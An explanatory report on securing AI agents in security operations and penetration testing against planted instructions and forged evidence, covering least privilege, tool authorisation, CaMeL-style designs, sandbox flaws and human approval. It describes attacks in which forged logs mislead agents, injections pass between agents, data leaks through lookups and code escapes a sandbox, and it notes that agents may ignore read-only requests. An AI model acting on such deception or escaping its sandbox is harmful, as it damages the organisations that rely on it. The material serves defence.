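Suppose a log entry records that an administrator switched off an alarm for maintenance. A forged entry can contain exactly the same words as a true one. If everything else the model reads is also the same, the probability of each answer is the same in both cases, so no amount of training on text can make the model accept the true entry and reject the forged one. Both the model and an input filter need further evidence to distinguish the entries, such as a maintenance record that the intruder could not have changed.

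In the ALIBI tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro never called malware benign when ordered to, but it usually did when given a false story about security software. The AIOps agents also resisted ordinary injections but usually accepted false explanations for errors.

Better models help when the false story conflicts with something else they can see, which may be why the newer models in the ALIBI tests never called the malware benign. But a careful forger could remove such contradictions, leaving fewer for a stronger model to notice. A model that notices them may still act unsafely, since models often attack honeypots they have recognised.

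Injection benchmarks do not measure whether an agent can recognize false evidence. In AgentDojo, an attack succeeds only if the agent carries out the attacker's action, so an agent that believed a false statement and wrote a wrong report would pass. A security team choosing a model therefore also needs to mix forged approvals, false version numbers and similar evidence with genuine records and check whether the agent reaches the right verdict. The genuine records should include real approvals and correct version numbers, because otherwise an agent could pass by distrusting everything.

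## What limits the harm when an agent has been misled?

No model or filter stops every manipulation, so the system around the agent should limit what a misled agent can do. An agent with no tool for deleting accounts can't delete one, even if it believes a forged log entry. This protection works against false evidence as well as planted instructions, because it doesn't depend on how the attacker fooled the model.

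### Fewer tools and narrower access

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task requires. A SOC agent that investigates alerts needs to search logs but not change them. A testing agent needs access to the client's servers, but not to the tester's email or another client's files.

Software outside the model has to enforce the limits on what a misled agent can do. Smith (2026), in *Gravwell AI Security Agents Have One Hard Limit*, interviewed the head of research at Gravwell, which sells a security data platform with its own agents. Those agents can't delete anything under any configuration. But once an agent has permission to write, telling it to only read until it's told to save is mostly a request, which the model may ignore.

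Narrow credentials still help after an intruder has taken over the agent's machine. A client can give the tester accounts that work only on the systems under test and expire when the test ends. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) recommend in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that an agent never have more access than its user. They also suggest replacing general commands with safer ones. For example, the file-search command "find" can also run programs, so an agent should get a search tool that can't.

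For a penetration test, a firewall outside the agent's machine can use the agreed scope as a fixed list of addresses and block traffic to all others. The firewall also restricts an intruder who has taken over that machine, unlike the guardrails that Pasquini and colleagues audited.

The firewall has to let the agent reach the target, though, so a hostile target can still receive anything the agent sends it. The tester therefore needs a new machine for each client, with no other client's data or keys on it, and should destroy it after the test. The firewall should also restrict domain-name lookups. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) describes an attack in which the model only wrote an answer, but hidden codes in it made the user's terminal send private data out in a lookup.

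Blocking outbound traffic makes the agent less useful, since it can no longer search the web for advisories or download tools. A separate agent with no client data could do that research, but its results would still need checking.

### Checking each action before it runs

Tool authorisation, which RARE-Guard used to refuse planted actions, can apply to every tool call an agent makes. In *AGENTCAP* (2026), software intercepts each call and forwards it only if the agent has permission for it.

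A company can test such a check without finding an attack that works on the model. *Bounded Agents* (2026) inserted the malicious tool call directly, as if the model had already been misled. The result depends mainly on the check, so it remains useful when the company changes models.

An agent can take a permitted action on the wrong target. *The Devil is in the Context* gives the example of an expected payment that goes to the wrong account. A SOC agent may have permission to isolate a machine but take the machine's name from a forged log entry. Checks on an agent's actions therefore have to cover the details of each call and, where possible, where those details came from.

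### Keeping hostile text away from the planner

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They describe six designs that follow this principle to different degrees. The last column of the table shows how each design applies to a SOC agent.

| Design | How it works | What a hostile log entry could still do |
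|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the model, but the agent can't investigate either |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any results | Change the details of a planned call, such as the account to suspend |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each entry and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Cause a wrong answer about that entry |
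| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another without tools reads the hostile text | Corrupt a value that the planner passes on without seeing it |
| Code then execute | The planner writes a complete program that calls the tools and the reading model | Corrupt a value, or change which part of the program runs |
| Context minimisation | The software removes text that the model no longer needs | Influence any step before the removal |

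An agent limited to a few harmless-looking tools can still be dangerous. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an agent that can only find and move files. A hostile file could cause it to move confidential documents to a public network drive.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, combines the dual-LLM and code-then-execute designs. Suppose an analyst asks an agent to check the logins to one account and suspend it if an attacker got in. The planning model receives only this request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that searches the sign-in log, uses a second model to judge whether a suspicious login succeeded, and suspends the account if the answer is yes. The second model reads the log but has no tools. The software that runs the program tracks which data each value came from, so it can enforce a policy such as never suspending an account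 whose name came from text that a visitor typed.

CaMeL protects much better against planted instructions than against planted evidence. A planted instruction to delete the log fails because the program contains no step that deletes it. A false note of approval may still succeed, because it can change the second model's answer from yes to no and leave the account open.

### What CaMeL achieves and what it costs

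In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on systems in which one agent delegates work to others. One of the researchers, Ilia Shumailov, also helped create CaMeL. They made 949 attacks on each of five models doing office, banking and travel tasks. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. For GPT-4.1, the success rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5%. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but the attacks did not adapt to the model.

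The few successful attacks all passed from one agent to another. One agent read hostile text as data and included it in a request to a second agent, which treated the whole request as an instruction from its user. The same could happen in a SOC if an investigating agent sends its summary to an agent that carries out containment. A version called multi-CaMeL sends instructions and untrusted data separately, and no attack succeeded against it.

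The drawback is that the agent completes fewer tasks. On AssetOpsBench, a separate set of tasks about industrial equipment, CaMeL reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. Most failures occurred because the planner had to write its program before seeing any data and could not add steps that the data made necessary.

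CaMeL's policies were off in these tests. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on banking tasks with and without them. It completed 67% of tasks with one model and 71% with another when the policies were off, but only 37.5% with each model when they were on. Among the attacks whose runs finished, five of 622 succeeded without policies and none of 588 with them. The policies stopped few extra attacks in this test because the fixed program had already defeated nearly all of them.

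Garby and colleagues also found gaps in how CaMeL tracks data, so its guarantee is weaker than its design suggests. Their agent, Randori, runs on software whose tracking they proved correct. It completed 65% to 75% of the tasks, depending on the model, and only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. A SOC agent would be vulnerable in the same way if an analyst told it to follow the repair instructions in a log.

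Investigations are harder for CaMeL than banking tasks because each finding affects what to look for next. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested several defences on 60 tasks that are open-ended in this way, such as managing code projects and shopping. Two of the alternatives to CaMeL, Progent and DRIFT, can adjust their restrictions while the agent works. The table gives the results for two older models. The task figures were measured without an attack.

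| Defence | GPT-4o: tasks completed | GPT-4o: attacks that succeeded | Gemini 2.5 Pro: tasks completed | Gemini 2.5 Pro: attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% | 51.7% | 20.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% | 25.0% | 1.6% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% | 36.7% | 1.1% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed no tasks. It may suit a fixed response procedure, but an agent that investigates freely or performs a penetration test needs a more flexible design. *APPA* (2026) suggests that such designs are improving. When APPA blocks an action, it offers the agent a permitted way to continue. In its tests, none of 720 attacks succeeded, and the agents completed 64% to 77% of their tasks. Those tasks were different from AgentDyn's, so the figures don't show how well APPA would do on AgentDyn.

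There is less evidence about attackers who adapt to these designs. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a preliminary test of one defence outside the model, in which 2.6% of adaptive attacks succeeded, compared with 4.2% of ordinary ones, but the sample size was only three.

### What a sandbox protects

If an agent runs hostile code, as in Friendly Fire, a sandbox may keep that code away from the rest of the computer. But the code can still read everything inside the sandbox, including any client data or keys the agent needs for its work.

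A sandbox also can't correct a false verdict, and it does little about actions the agent is supposed to take outside it. For example, a SOC agent suspends an account by sending a request to the company's login system. The sandbox has to allow that request, so it can't stop the agent from suspending the wrong account.

The sandbox software may also have flaws. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) lists two from 2026 in Claude Code. One of them, described in NVD's *CVE-2026-25725*, let hostile code inside the sandbox leave settings that later ran commands with the host computer's full privileges. Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.2, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026).

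NVD's *CVE-2026-39861* (2026) classifies the other flaw as a failure to keep file access within a permitted folder. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-39861* (2026) lists versions before 2.1.64 as affected. Neither the sandboxed code nor the part of Claude Code outside the sandbox could write beyond that folder on its own without the user's approval, but together they could. Testing each part separately might therefore have missed the flaw.

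INCIBE rates both flaws as high severity. The AI Now Institute cites them as a reason not to rely on a sandbox alone, since an intruder who can run code inside one can look for a way out. A disposable machine with nothing valuable on it limits the harm if the intruder escapes, provided the machine can't reach the rest of the tester's network.

### One misled agent and three proposed actions

Suppose an intruder has taken over a company's web server and is copying files from it at night. The intruder plants records to make it look as if an administrator working from the payment server is responsible. The SOC agent treats the records as genuine and proposes to isolate the payment server, delete the administrator's account and close the alert. All three actions follow from the false conclusion and help the intruder.

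*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends that sensitive tools offer a preview, a confirmation step and a way to undo the action. The table shows how a company could apply these safeguards.

| Proposed action | What runs automatically | What a person can approve | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the payment server | A preview, sent to the analyst on duty | Isolation that leaves the security team connected | Reconnect the server, though the lost sales may not return |
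| Delete the administrator's account | A 15-minute suspension that also ends open sessions | A longer suspension | Restore access, though the administrator has lost working time |
| Close the alert | Nothing while another action is in force or awaiting approval | Closing the alert | Reopen it, if somebody discovers the mistake |

Whether an agent should isolate a machine immediately depends on what the machine does. The agent could isolate an ordinary laptop immediately, because a mistake would do little harm. To find out what the machine does, it should check the company's inventory, not the suspicious log. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск*, an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, warns that automatic protection without this information could halt sales or cut off backups.

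The agent has no tool for deleting accounts, because deletion can destroy files and records that the investigation needs. A suspension stops an intruder just as well, as long as it also ends open sessions. The same reasoning supports the temporary measures that *Optional Traps* recommends.

Closing an alert looks like the least harmful action because reopening it takes a second. But nobody will reopen it without a reason, and the intruder can continue in the meantime. Antipov therefore separates closing one alert from ending the whole investigation and wants strict limits on an agent's right to do the latter. For routine alerts, a company could let the agent close them and have a person check a random sample. If the person checks 5% and the agent has wrongly closed ten alerts from one intrusion, the chance that the sample includes at least one is

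1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

### When the intruder wants the company to block people

An intruder can also cause harm by triggering automatic containment. Many systems lock an account after several wrong passwords, so anyone who knows the usernames can already lock out employees. An agent that responds to more kinds of evidence gives the intruder more ways to do this. For example, forged records of malware downloads could lead the agent to lock out the whole finance department.

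Whether to act automatically depends on the cost of a mistake. Let p be the probability that the suspected attack is real, D the damage from waiting for a person and B the cost of blocking someone wrongly. Blocking immediately is better on average if pD > (1 − p)B, which is the same as

p > B / (B + D).

Suppose waiting would cost $5,000 if an attack is real. If blocking a laptop for 15 minutes would cost $50 in a false alarm, the agent should block it when the probability of a real attack is above about 1%. If isolating the payment server would cost $20,000 in a false alarm, the probability has to be above 80%. An intruder who can forge the evidence makes this probability hard to estimate, so actions with a high false-alarm cost need evidence from a source that the intruder couldn't have changed.

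Limiting the number of blocks also helps. If the agent can suspend at most four accounts an hour, for 15 minutes each, then on average no more than one account is suspended at a time. The agent should be unable to suspend emergency administrator accounts, because the company may need them to reverse the agent's mistakes. It also shouldn't renew a suspension without approval, or the intruder could keep somebody locked out by repeating the same trick.

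If the agent can suspend only four accounts an hour, an intruder could trick it into suspending four innocent employees, then log in with a stolen account that the agent can no longer suspend. The software should therefore call a person as soon as the agent reaches its limit and pass any further requests to them.

Agents will also block legitimate activity when no intruder is involved. According to Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* (2026), 63% of respondents in the SANS survey that Bromiley described reported significant shortcomings when AI detected or responded to threats, with false positives among the main problems.

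### Do people catch the agent's mistakes?

Requiring approval helps only if the person notices that something is wrong. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested this with 167 professional security analysts. Bono works at Microsoft, which sells the agent in the trial. Each analyst judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group of 56 saw the agent's verdict and a short explanation, and a control group of 52 had no AI help. The other 59 received the emails in an order based on the agent's verdicts but didn't know about the agent.

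The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono created some by changing its verdicts and writing explanations to match. Each analyst's set included one malicious email with a false "non-malicious" verdict and one harmless email with a false "malicious" verdict. The table shows how often analysts misjudged each kind of email.

| Email | Agent's verdict | Wrong with the agent's verdict | Wrong in the control group |
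|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Correct | 12% | 18% |
| Malicious | Wrong | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless | Correct | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless | Wrong | 54% | 48% |

When the agent wrongly called an email safe, analysts who saw this verdict missed the attack 2.7 times as often as the control group. This trial is probably the basis for Antipov's statement that analysts missed three times as many attacks after an AI had told them "safe". If so, the statement holds only for emails the agent got wrong. Overall, the agent helped. Even with its accuracy set to 80%, analysts who reviewed only the emails it called malicious found 3.1 times as many attacks per minute as the control group, with no significant difference in the share of attacks they found.

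Bono concludes that analysts should not review the emails the agent calls harmless, because they usually agree with the agent. This makes sense for ordinary errors but less so against an attacker who knows how to fool the agent. If every malicious email got a false "non-malicious" verdict, a company that closes those reports automatically would catch none of the attacks. At the rates in the table, analysts would catch 54% if they saw the verdict and 83% if they didn't. An email designed to fool an agent might also be harder for people to recognise, which the trial did not test.

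The last row matters for blocks that an attacker provokes. Analysts accepted more than half of the false accusations, but the control group did almost as badly, so the emails themselves probably looked suspicious. The pay scheme may also have contributed, because analysts earned four points for recognising a malicious email and only one for recognising a harmless one. Still, a person who reviews proposed blocks may approve many that an intruder has provoked.

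It can help to have a person decide what to do before seeing the agent's proposal. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research in which people relied less on an AI's advice when they had to decide first. In the payment server example, the analyst could read the original records and choose a response before seeing what the agent proposed. This takes longer, so it suits a few serious actions better than every request.

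### Approval and fast attacks

Frequent requests for approval take up people's time as well as making them careless. Antipov cites a survey by the security company Vectra AI in which organisations received an average of nearly 3,000 alerts a day. If an agent asked for approval on 5% of them and each request took five minutes to check properly, the team would spend

0.05 × 3,000 × 5 minutes = 12.5 hours

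a day on approvals. A company can reduce this load by letting the agent take cheap, reversible actions alone and asking people only about the others.

Waiting for an analyst also gives an intruder more time to act. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) reports that attackers exploited one new flaw within 24 hours of the publication of a demonstration exploit, and another within 36 hours. Those figures measure how soon attacks begin. The ConnectWise attacks better show how fast intruders move inside a network. In several of them, the hackers had privileged access less than three hours after first contact. A ten-minute wait for an analyst uses about 6% of three hours, but if nobody looks until morning, the intruder may already have finished.

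A short automatic suspension can cover the time until someone answers, so it has to last longer than the team's usual response time. A 15-minute suspension ends too early if the person on call at night needs half an hour to reach a computer. The company also has to decide in advance what happens if nobody answers. For an ordinary laptop, keeping it isolated is probably safer. For a payment server, the company may prefer to keep it running and call a second person.
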